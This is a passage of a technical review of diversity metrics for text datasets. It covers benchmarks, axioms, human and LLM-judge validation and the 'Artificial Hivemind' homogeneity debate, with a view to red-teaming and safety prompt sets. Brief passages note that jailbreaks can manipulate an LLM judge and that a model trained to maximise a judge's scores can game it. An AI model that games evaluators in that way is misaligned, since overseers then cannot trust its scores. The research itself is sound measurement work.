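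Su and colleagues argue that this noise affects all five datasets in a sequence about equally, so it should not change their order. Their evidence is weak. They checked only 50 sentences per level, so each error rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the variety sequence, the error rate was 12% with 10 topics, 28% with 30 and 20% with 50, so off-topic sentences could account for some of the change in the scores.

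The benchmark also tests only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. For example, graph entropy for 10,000 texts cannot exceed about 92,102. The score is about 92,052 if the distances from each text have a standard deviation of 10% of their mean, and about 92,030 if the standard deviation is 12%. A measure can order five datasets perfectly with differences this small, but a developer who sees two such scores cannot tell whether the gap matters.

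Every item in the benchmark is a single English sentence, and none is an attack, refusal or preference pair. Jailbreaks, by contrast, are often several paragraphs long. The benchmark is good evidence about which formulas fail under easy conditions, but much weaker evidence that the best of them would work on safety data.

### Near-copies and merged solutions

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, used data closer to alignment data. They took 400 instructions from Dolly, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and replaced 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of them with close neighbours of the remaining instructions, keeping the size of the set and its mix of tasks the same. Their own measure, PLDiv, had the highest correlation with the share of instructions left in place, ahead of Vendi and DCScore.

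The version of PLDiv in this test builds the same shortest network as MST dispersion, then sums the squared lengths of its links and divides by four. A near-copy adds only a very short link, so it contributes almost nothing to the score. The experiment suits such a measure because Ba and colleagues chose the replacements by cosine similarity between embeddings. It tests whether a score changes when vectors move closer together, but not whether the embedding model gives similar vectors to instructions with the same meaning.

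Another of their experiments used 90 problems, nearly all from olympiads, with two correct solutions each. They gradually replaced the steps of the second solution with paraphrases of the first, until only one method remained. The Vendi score fell by 4.2% and DCScore by 0.7%. Each fell for at least 87 of the 90 problems, but a developer could easily dismiss such small falls. A version of PLDiv that measures loops fell by 59.5%. Two solutions that share a question and an answer form a loop, which closes as their steps become alike. This version needs data with that structure, so it would help little with a list of unrelated prompts.

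### Three axioms

Controlled data can show how a measure behaves on the cases someone thought to build. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, instead set out three rules, or axioms, that a measure should obey for any set of a fixed size:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances between items grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
- **Uniqueness:** if a copy of another item replaces an item that had no copy, the score must fall.
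- **Continuity:** tiny changes in the distances must not make the score jump.

Three prompts are enough to show mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and the RKE score all violating uniqueness. Suppose the embeddings of prompts A and B are at right angles, and prompt C lies halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. Replacing C with a copy of A leaves only two distinct prompts, yet the mean pairwise distance rises from 0.53 to 0.67. The Vendi score stays at 1.89 and the RKE score at 1.80. Prompt C could be an attack that combines two known techniques, which a red team might particularly want to keep.

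Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that none of the existing measures they examined obeys all three axioms:

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| RKE score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendi score | No | No | Yes |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of nearest-neighbour distances | No | No | Yes |
| Share of items that are distinct | No | Yes | No |

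In one example, three vectors lie on a circle, and moving one of them away from the other two lowers the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. The score falls because it treats opposite directions as similar, which rarely matters for text embeddings. But in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) found that the score can also fall with a Gaussian kernel, where all similarities are positive. When they moved two of three points further apart and kept the other distances fixed, the score fell from 2.294 to 2.288.

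They also measured how often the axioms fail on real embeddings, using 5,000 sets of ten photographs and a Gaussian kernel for Vendi and RKE. Replacing one image with a copy of another raised mean pairwise distance in 18.9% of cases, RKE in 12.7% and Vendi in 1.8%. They then increased one distance at a time. When the typical increase was about 5%, the Vendi score fell in fewer than 0.1% of cases. With the largest possible increases, it fell in a third of cases, always by less than 1%. On this evidence, Vendi's violations of the axioms are mostly small, while mean pairwise distance often violates the uniqueness axiom.

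Mean pairwise distance probably fails more often in large sets. When a copy of text y replaces text x, the sum of all pairwise distances changes by y's total distance to the other texts, minus x's total distance to them, minus the distance between x and y. In a set of thousands of texts, that last term hardly matters. Since y has the larger total in about half of all replacements, the score would rise in nearly half of them, although each rise would be very small.

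Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that obey all three axioms, but both take too long to compute exactly for all but small sets. Ban and colleagues offer a more practical measure for points in ordinary space, such as embeddings. It places an identical mound of volume 1 over each point and adds up the volume the mounds cover, counting any overlap only once. Two points score 1 if they are identical and almost 2 if they are far apart. Random sampling can estimate the score in time proportional to the number of texts.

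However, Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any measure with uniqueness and continuity must ignore how copies are distributed among the items. A set of 100 texts with 50 copies of each of two prompts must therefore score the same as a set with 99 copies of one prompt and one copy of the other. Their Vendi scores are 2 and 1.06. A developer who cares about balance may reasonably prefer Vendi here, even though it breaks an axiom.

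### What a test on safety prompts would need

A test on safety prompts would need sets whose true diversity is known from how they were made. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) give a useful example in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite between 0.1% and 10% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set, producing about the same total each time, so sets with fewer starting problems had more rewrites of each. Their diversity score, which measures how well a set covers a reference set, rose with the number of starting problems. The reference set also consisted of GPT-4.1 rewrites, so the model's writing style could not be mistaken for a difference in content.

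The datasets being compared need to be the same size. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, each set contained all the text of the previous one plus a new topic, so the number of topics and the amount of text grew together.

For attack prompts, a developer could use the grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles from *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. Each set might have 1,540 prompts, 110 per risk category, spread evenly over 1, 2, 5, 10 or 11 styles, so that only the number of styles changes between sets. The step from 10 styles to 11 is deliberately small because developers often have to compare sets that differ by about that much. Prompts in different styles would need similar lengths, since length affects some models' embeddings.

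Another sequence should keep the same requests and styles and vary only the wording. For a red-teaming set, a useful score would hardly change. If rewording raises the score as much as adding five new attack styles does, the developer can't use the score to look for new kinds of attack. Repeating every sequence with fresh prompts would show how much the score varies by chance.

People would also have to check that the prompts match their labels. They would need to check about 270 prompts at each of the two levels, rather than 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 18% to 28%.

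If a score fails the test, training a simple classifier to predict the attack style from the embeddings would help the developer decide whether to replace the formula or the embedding model. If the classifier succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the embeddings contain the information and the formula is missing it. If it does no better than chance, another formula applied to the same vectors is unlikely to help.

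## Do the scores agree with people's judgments of diversity?

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on embeddings partly because they capture semantic diversity, which the paper calls "typically what humans intend". Human ratings support this assumption for small sets with large differences, but much more weakly for finer differences. None of the rating studies used safety data.

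### How people rate diversity

The usual method is to show someone a prompt with several responses and ask them to rate how diverse the responses are, from 1 to 5. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2021) was an early systematic test of whether people can do this reliably. Graduate students in a pilot gave low diversity scores to varied sets of responses that were badly written. They also struggled to rate sets of more than ten responses.

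In the main study, Tevet and Berant therefore had each rater first write a response to the prompt, to make sure they had read it. The rater then scored the quality of one response and was told to ignore quality when judging diversity. Each set got ten ratings, and each experiment used 200 sets, the smallest numbers at which the results were stable. Each "human score" is thus an average over ten people, which is less noisy than one person's opinion.

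People also disagree about what should vary. Tevet and Berant took sets that differed mainly in content diversity and asked some raters to judge only the diversity of content and others the diversity of form, meaning wording and sentence structure. Form ratings still rose with content diversity, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 across three writing tasks. Either the raters could not separate form from content, or the sets with more varied content also had more varied wording. The second explanation is hard to rule out because saying different things almost always takes different words.

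Average ratings of pairs of responses tracked a known change in diversity slightly less well than ratings of whole sets (0.74 against 0.81) and cost three times as much, although pairs might seem easier to judge because raters have less to keep in mind. The comparison is not quite fair to pair ratings, because they used sets of five responses while the whole-set ratings used sets of ten.

### People against automatic metrics

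Tevet and Berant's content test uses sets of responses already known to have high or low content diversity. For each prompt, a worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then rephrased one of them five times. This gave 100 sets with varied content and 100 that expressed a single idea in different words, for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to a comment and continuing a three-word prompt. Other workers rated the sets.

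The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the type of set, then the share of sets that the best single cut-off classifies correctly. Distinct n-grams is the share of word sequences that are unique. Sentence-BERT is a 2019 embedding model, and its score here ranks sets in the same order as mean pairwise distance.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
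| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Human ratings | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |

Because the test has only two types of set, a measure without ties that separated them perfectly would reach a correlation of about 0.87 rather than 1, so the human ratings of story endings are close to the maximum. People did better than the embedding score on every task, although with 200 sets their two-point lead on replies could easily be chance. In a harder version of the replies test, which used sets chosen so that distinct n-grams carried no information, people scored 0.7 and Sentence-BERT 0.6.

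The order changed when Tevet and Berant had a language model write the responses and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Distinct n-grams correlated most strongly with temperature, at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They conclude that temperature mostly changes form. A metric that rises with temperature may be measuring something that people consider superficial.

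### Newer measures on the same ratings

In *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) reused the rated sets from the temperature experiment to test PLDiv, the shortest-network measure from the previous section. They compared it with Vendi, DCScore and MagArea, which adds up an effective number of points over a range of distance scales. For each measure, they used a linear regression to predict the average human rating from the score.

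The comparison used five embedding models: Sentence-BERT, MiniLM, MPNet, and the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. PLDiv predicted human ratings of replies best with all five. With the two Qwen3 models, it also predicted ratings best for story endings and three-word prompts. With the three older models, PLDiv and Vendi did about equally well on those two tasks, and both beat DCScore and MagArea. The error bars on the human ratings were wide, so this is reasonable evidence that PLDiv is competitive, but weak evidence that it is better than Vendi.

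The choice of kernel also mattered, but this was tested only against temperature. Replacing cosine similarity with a Gaussian kernel made the competing metrics much worse at predicting temperature, especially DCScore. PLDiv remained the best predictor with either cosine or straight-line distance. People's judgments of which sets are diverse don't match the ordering by temperature, so this result doesn't show which kernel best matches human judgment.

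The rated sets are also an easy case for many metrics. At a temperature of 0.25, one set of story endings included the sentence "It was a fire" four times. A metric can do fairly well on such data just by detecting repeats, and exact copies add nothing to a PLDiv score. Ba and colleagues did not use Tevet and Berant's content test, which would have shown whether PLDiv can distinguish five different ideas from five rewordings of one idea.

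Sorting texts into groups is less vague than rating them on a five-point scale. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), three annotators counted the clusters in each of ten batches of texts. Their counts had a rank correlation of 0.92 with both the Vendi score and the average distance under a Gaussian kernel, and 0.39 with the share of distinct word pairs. With only ten batches, the 95% interval around 0.92 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.98. The agreement is still strong, but these results cannot show which of the two embedding scores people would prefer.

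*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 87% agreement between the Vendi score and the majority judgment of experts who compared sets of research proposals. The paper calls its human validation limited in scale.

### When the text is bad

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared 12 metrics on thousands of pairs of sentence sets. In their main task, each set contains four sentences written by a language model, all using the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". Having people rate that many pairs would have been expensive, so GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the sets instead. It scored each set five times on a scale of 1 to 5, and the set with the higher average counted as more diverse.

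Five people with linguistic training compared 70 pairs of sets to check GPT-4o's judgments. Their choices matched GPT-4o's 80.6% of the time on average. Agreement among the five, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45. If both answers were about equally common, this means two people chose the same set about 73% of the time. Assuming their errors were independent, even a judge that was always right would match individual people only about 84% of the time, so GPT-4o was close to the best achievable rate on this sample.

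The sample contained only well-written sentences, but the main comparison also included bad ones. Zhang and colleagues made these by asking for nonsense, swapping nouns within a sentence, or shuffling all its words. They never compared a good set with a bad one, and they dropped pairs in which GPT-4o's average ratings differed by less than 0.5. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each of six metrics agreed with GPT-4o, for sentences from three language models.

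| Metric | GPT-4-turbo, good | GPT-4-turbo, bad | Qwen2.5, good | Qwen2.5, bad | Llama 3.1, good | Llama 3.1, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 (overlap of word sequences) | 73.5 | 27.6 | 68.4 | 35.3 | 66.6 | 39.8 |
| Distinct-4 (share of unique four-word sequences) | 61.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 66.6 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 72.3 | 80.7 | 71.7 | 87.2 | 74.4 | 69.6 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 80.2 | 80.8 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 70.4 |
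| Vendi, order 1 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 73.0 | 88.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 |
| Vendi, order 0.5 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 | 76.9 | 69.8 |

Over all pairs, Vendi with embeddings did best, at 73% to 81% agreement for orders 0.5 and 1. Mean nearest-neighbour distance was close behind, and the gaps between the embedding metrics were mostly within the margin of error. But much of their lead over self-BLEU came from the bad sentences. On good sentences from GPT-4-turbo, mean pairwise distance did no better than self-BLEU.

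Self-BLEU fails on bad text because it measures the word sequences that sentences share, and shuffling the words breaks up those sequences. On a scale of 0 to 100, its diversity score for the GPT-4-turbo sentences rose from 79.5 to 96.8 after shuffling. Mean pairwise distance hardly changed, from 26.8 to 27.6, but nonsense sentences raised it to 42.0, so a developer who used this score alone would choose nonsense over coherent text. The agreement figures do not reflect this error because no pair included both good and bad text. Automated attackers can produce gibberish, so developers should remove incoherent prompts before computing the score.

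Two other results call for caution. Zhang and colleagues report average Vendi scores for the nonsense sets of 2.59 at order 0.5 and 2.63 at order 1, which cannot both be right because the score never rises with the order. Mean nearest-neighbour distance also differed widely between two types of set that each contain two ideas. It was 3.1 for sets with two sentences and a paraphrase of each, but 9.5 for sets with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one unrelated sentence. The second figure is higher because the unrelated sentence has no close neighbour, whereas every sentence in the first type of set has one.

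The findings on bad text also depend on an instruction to GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as genuine diversity. People might well agree with that rule, but the check on 70 pairs did not test whether they do. On two other commonsense datasets, the advantage of embeddings was smaller or absent. In one, all 12 metrics agreed with GPT-4o on 74% to 77% of pairs. In the other, embedding metrics agreed with it on 67% to 68% of pairs, compared with 59% to 62% for word-based metrics.

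### Different wording or a different approach

Judging diversity in alignment and evaluation data is often harder than judging whether four sentences are varied, because a developer may need to know whether two prompts exploit different weaknesses or just phrase the same attack differently. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to test a comparable distinction in mathematics, between a solution's strategy and its wording.

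The study used 20 competition problems and four pairs of correct, model-written solutions to each. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field labeled the 80 pairs, with two independent labels per pair.

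The two labels agreed for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% if people had guessed. Agreement was 91% for algebra but 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. So even with a written definition, people often disagreed about what counts as a different approach in two of the three subjects. Lee and colleagues settled the disputed pairs themselves.

Distances based on embeddings or on pairs of adjacent words often contradicted these labels. In one example, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra. A third used a different idea but had notation similar to the second's. By both distances, the second solution was closer to the third than to the first.

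Lee and colleagues trace such errors to two causes. The first is shared scaffolding, the material that nearly every correct solution contains, such as the problem's conditions, routine setup and the answer format. To measure it, they took each word in a solution, found the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaged these shares. The median across problems was 61%. Both distances were much worse at separating approaches on problems with more scaffolding.

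The second cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small edits pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches. Also changing the whole presentation, such as from compact to wordy, added little to the effect.

An invented example shows how the two causes combine. Suppose that 60% of an embedding's squared length reflects the setup, 30% the wording and 10% the approach, in perpendicular directions. Two solutions with the same setup and approach but unrelated wording have a similarity of 0.7, which is a distance of 0.3. Two with the same setup and wording but different approaches have a similarity of 0.9, which is a distance of 0.1. No formula that uses only these similarities can rank the two pairs correctly.

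Attack prompts probably have both problems. Two jailbreaks may share a long role-play story but differ in the one sentence that makes each work, and an automated attacker may reword a single trick many times.

### One approach against two, and three against four

To test whole sets, Lee and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions to 469 problems by approach. They built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set had exactly one more approach than the other, and counted how often each metric scored the set with more approaches higher. Besides the two distances, they tested self-BLEU, the share of equations that are unique, and a method that embeds a language model's summary of each solution's steps.

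The metrics did well when comparing one approach with two, but much worse when comparing two with three or three with four. The same pattern appeared with solutions from three different models, with other embedding models, and on harder olympiad problems.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. A set of four solutions has six pairs. Going from one approach to two, with two solutions each, changes four pairs from "same" to "different", and each later step changes only one. A perfect distance measure, which gives 0 to pairs with the same approach and 1 to pairs with different ones, would average 0, 0.67, 0.83 and 1 for sets with one to four approaches. The later steps are a quarter as large as the first, so the same amount of noise obscures them more.

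The metrics also made many errors on single pairs, where no averaging takes place, so averaging cannot explain all of their errors. Cosine distance was the weakest of the three metrics in that test for all three models, and overlap of adjacent words was the strongest for two of them. Embedding metrics had generally done better than word-based metrics on commonsense sentences. The difference may arise because all solutions to a problem share a topic, while a particular technique often has its own notation. A metric that matches people's judgments on one kind of text may not do so on another.

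### Language models as judges

If embeddings miss the difference that matters, a developer can ask a language model to judge diversity directly. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen and colleagues use an LLM judge's 1-to-5 rating as a main measure of diversity and report that their method raised the rating from 1.92 to 3.43. Some researchers debating whether language models all write alike also count ideas using labels assigned by a model. How far to trust such figures depends on how the model's judgments compare with people's on the same task.

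Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges against their 80 human labels, and each agreed with 85% of them. This is not evidence that either judge is better than people, even though annotators agreed with each other only 80% of the time. The judges were compared with the final labels, and by that measure the annotators averaged 90%, because an annotator's own label matched the final one in every undisputed pair and, on average, in half of the disputed ones. The 90% is inflated, since the annotators' labels helped to determine the final ones.

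A single agreement rate also does not show whether a judge fails on easy cases or hard ones. Both judges reached 85%, but GPT-5.2 got 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs right and only 6 of the 16 disputed ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 got 57 and 11. GPT-5.2's record may be the better of the two, because the disputed labels are less certain.

Judges also need careful instructions. When Zhang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was randomised. They switched to having it score each set and added eight examples on which human annotators had agreed closely. Lee and colleagues' judge at first counted solutions as separate approaches when they differed only in notation, formatting or an extra checking step. In their final instructions, they list such differences as irrelevant and tell the judge to group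 solutions together when in doubt.

A more serious risk is that the judge and the metric make the same mistakes. For example, both may score unusual wording as if it were a new idea. Suppose a metric picks the set that people prefer in 65% of comparisons, and a judge does so in 80%. If their errors are independent, the metric agrees with the judge 59% of the time. If the judge errs only where the metric also errs, they agree 85% of the time. The metric matches human judgment equally often in both cases, so high agreement with the judge can make it look better validated than it is.

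Checking the results with a second language model helps, and Lee and colleagues' conclusions held under both of their judges. But two models trained on similar text could still miss the same thing. GPT-5.2 also generated the candidate approaches used to select the 469 problems, so the selection likely excluded problems whose alternative solutions GPT-5.2 could not generate, before any judging took place.

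On safety data, an LLM judge may not recognise a new type of attack as new. Some models may refuse to rate harmful prompts, and a jailbreak might change the judge's behaviour, since jailbreaks are designed to manipulate language models. A judge also becomes less reliable once a model is trained to maximise its scores, as a later section explains.

### From ten outputs to a dataset of thousands

None of these studies asked people to rate the diversity of red-teaming prompts, refusals or other safety data. The closest evidence concerns stories, commonsense sentences, research proposals and mathematics. Raters might agree less on safety prompts, because they may need to know how an attack works to tell whether another one is different. A study of attack prompts would need raters who know the field and a definition as explicit as Lee and colleagues'.

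Most of the ratings also cover sets of ten or fewer texts written for the same prompt. The topic barely varies within such a set, so variation in content and wording can stand out. A red-teaming set usually mixes topics, so a score that correctly ranks sets of ten replies to one comment could still rank two large prompt sets by their mix of topics.

People cannot make up for this by rating random samples of ten. Suppose one dataset has 100 equally common kinds of attack and another has 1,000. A sample of ten has a 63% chance of containing ten different kinds if it comes from the first dataset and a 96% chance if it comes from the second, so the two samples would often look equally diverse to a rater. About nine samples in ten would also miss a kind of attack that makes up 1% of a dataset.

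Su and colleagues' benchmark uses sets of 10,000 texts, but its correct answers come from Wikipedia's categories rather than people's judgments of the sets. Studies of small sets also tend to leave out pairs that are close in diversity. Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs with similar ratings, and *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* left out pairs of image sets that annotators found equally diverse. Agreement is likely to be lower than in these studies when two candidate datasets differ only slightly.

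Judgments of random pairs carry over to large datasets better than ratings of small sets do. If people label each pair as the same kind of attack or different kinds, the share of "same" answers estimates the share of same-kind pairs in the whole dataset, and 1 divided by that share is the effective number of kinds at order 2. The method needs many labels when there are many kinds. With 100 equally common kinds, 500 random pairs would contain only about five matches, which would be consistent with anywhere from about 40 to 300 kinds.

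A developer with less time could have people label only the pairs that the embedding model places close together and some that it places moderately far apart. If people call a close pair different, the score is missing a distinction. Rewordings that inflate the score will show up as moderately distant pairs that people call the same. Because the developer picks these pairs by their similarity, the error rate among them does not apply to the whole dataset.

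## What should a diversity score be compared with?

An average cosine similarity of 0.8 would be unusually high for texts on unrelated subjects, but it might be normal for a hundred requests for help with the same kind of fraud. To interpret a score, a developer needs a baseline, a comparison set that shows what score is normal. A dispute over whether language models all write alike shows how much the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

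### The Artificial Hivemind claim

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper a best paper award.

Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions with many acceptable answers from real conversations with chatbots. They had each of their models answer each question 50 times, with settings that encourage varied output, and they report 25 models in detail. In 79% of the combinations of model and question, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8 under an OpenAI embedding model. Answers from two different models to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. As a baseline, the researchers paired answers at random from the whole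 collection, and these pairs had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### A more demanding baseline

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the reanalysis discussed in the section on formulas. Jiang and colleagues had privately shared answers from 43 models. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed the answers to 50 of the questions, using the same embedding model.

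They first reproduced the original baseline. Answers to different questions had a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8. But these questions can be unrelated. For example, one asks for a blurb about an invented religion, and another asks what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same question from almost any competent writer, human or machine, would be far more similar than answers to different questions, simply because both stay on topic.

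A more demanding baseline is a pair of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways. For all 50 questions, they clustered the embeddings and kept pairs from different clusters. For 15 of them, they also had a language model read 100 answers per question and assign each answer one core idea.

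| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | Not given | 0.05% |
| Same question, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

Clustering embeddings and then comparing the same embeddings is partly circular, but the labels, which come from the text alone, give nearly the same median. There is still no exact rule for how finely to divide ideas. If the labels are too fine, pairs that share an idea count as different, which makes the baseline too high.

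The baseline also varies greatly between questions. With clustering, the typical similarity between different ideas was 0.26 for one question and 0.90 for another, so no single threshold can suit every question. Even within a question, cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. It was typically higher for a pair with the same labelled idea than for a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time.

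Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used Jiang and colleagues' 100 questions and the same embedding model to study when in training the answers become alike. They found that after the first stage of training on instructions, most questions had an average similarity above 0.7, and they interpreted this as strong convergence. But answers with different ideas also reach 0.70 to 0.72, so an average above 0.7 is weak evidence that the answers shared an idea.

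Fortier and colleagues have better evidence from counting what each metaphor compares its subject to, which requires no similarity threshold. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including one that called time a sandwich. The model then wrote 100 metaphors about time, and 48 of them compared it to a river.

### What survives of the claim

The reanalysis weakens the claim but does not refute it. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs still passed 0.8 in a run with min-p, a sampling method intended to add variety. That is about twice the share for pairs from different clusters and three times the share for pairs with different labelled ideas.

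This excess implies substantial real repetition. Even if every pair with the same idea passed 0.8, at least 43% to 52% of the original pairs would have to share an idea for 61% to pass. This assumes that one model's different ideas are no closer together than those in the baseline. That could be wrong, because the baseline draws on many models, and a single model's phrasing habits may bring its answers closer together.

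It is also unclear what the 61% is a share of. Jiang and colleagues say response pairs, but the chart it comes from seems to show averages for whole questions, as their 79% does. If so, the 61% should be compared with the share of questions on which the different-idea pairs typically exceed 0.8, which was 22% with clustering and 7% with labels. The surviving effect would then be larger than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

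The evidence against the two clusters of time metaphors is stronger. Of the original answers from the 43 models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, fewer than the 4.5% that used a thief. A two-dimensional plot of these answers captures only 18% to 19% of the variance, so it can easily misrepresent their structure. However, one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives is hardly more diverse than two clusters, so repetition is still a concern.

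Another of the original measurements was compared with only one extreme. For each question, Jiang and colleagues found the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight, and it would be one if the models never overlapped. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the other extreme, in which it makes no difference which model wrote an answer. Each model would then be missing from a random 50 answers with a probability of about 0.125, so the expected count would be 25 × 0.875, or about 22. Eight is closer to no overlap than to complete mixing, but neither extreme shows what count to expect from 25 varied writers.

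Jiang and colleagues had already conceded part of the criticism in their paper, which lists as a limitation that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

### People as a baseline

The original worry was that language models will narrow human expression, and testing that requires human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so constantly may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot sample of human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use it.

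Davey and colleagues, whose multilingual comparison is in the section on embedding models, do have a human baseline. Different people's answers to the same questions had an average similarity of 0.657, far above what unrelated texts usually reach, but repeated answers from one model averaged 0.857. This difference between people and the model is the most direct support for the Hivemind claim.

Davey and colleagues deliberately compare one model with many people. This makes sense if the concern is that many people will rely on the same model, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than one person would. They also report that most pairs of different models were more alike than pairs of people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on AI and human legal judgments, reports that Wenger and Kenett found a similar result on standard creativity tests, even after controlling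 for the structure of the answers.

A human baseline can still mislead if the two sets differ in other ways. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. Model-written answers had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for human answers. But the model answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, while the human answers had a median of 12 words and one theme. Two answers that each mention four themes are more likely to overlap, and length alone raises similarity under some embedding models. A fairer comparison would match the answers for length.

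### Two reference points instead of one

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, put each score on a scale between two reference points. They collected at least 30 answers per question from each of 18 models and measured three average distances: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any question. They then calculated

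normalised similarity = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

The result is 1 if outputs from different models are as similar as outputs from the same model, and 0 if they are as different as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, which gives a result of 0.905. For BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, the result was 0.341. Qiu and colleagues conclude that outputs from different models are similar in meaning but differ in wording.

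The scale makes different measures easier to compare, but the random pairs have the same weakness as Jiang and colleagues' baseline. Suppose different ideas answering the same question were 0.30 apart under this embedding model, roughly the distance Schaeffer and colleagues found under another one. Using 0.30 instead of 0.895 as the reference point would lower the normalised similarity from 0.905 to 0.62. Qiu and colleagues advise using the scale only to rank measures, and they report the raw distances beside it.

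They also had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings had a 0.417 correlation with these ratings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.606, although 90 pairs are too few to establish which method is better. The choice of method matters for claims about trends, because the average distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% between 2024 and 2026 with whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% with sentence matching.

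### A higher score without clearly more ideas

Judging whether a change has worked also requires a baseline. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p results that developers need to solve the problem in training. But min-p's failure supports this conclusion only if min-p normally increases diversity, and an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by its inventors had found no such benefit. Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five rewordings. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

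| Measure, averaged or pooled over the 12 topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Participation ratio | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |
| Share of the most common idea, among classified answers | 48% | 34% |

Effective rank nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by only about a fifth, which was not statistically significant. A developer who measured only effective rank might report almost three times as many kinds of answer. Longer answers cannot explain the rise in effective rank, because the poet prompt made answers about 26% shorter.

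The idea count can miss rare ideas, though. A language model labelled 100 answers per topic and prompt, and an idea counted only if at least ten answers expressed it. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% with the plain prompt to between 39% and 45% with the two rewordings tested this way. Some of those answers may contain new but rare ideas. The experiment therefore shows that effective rank is not a count of ideas, but it doesn't show how many ideas the poet prompt added.

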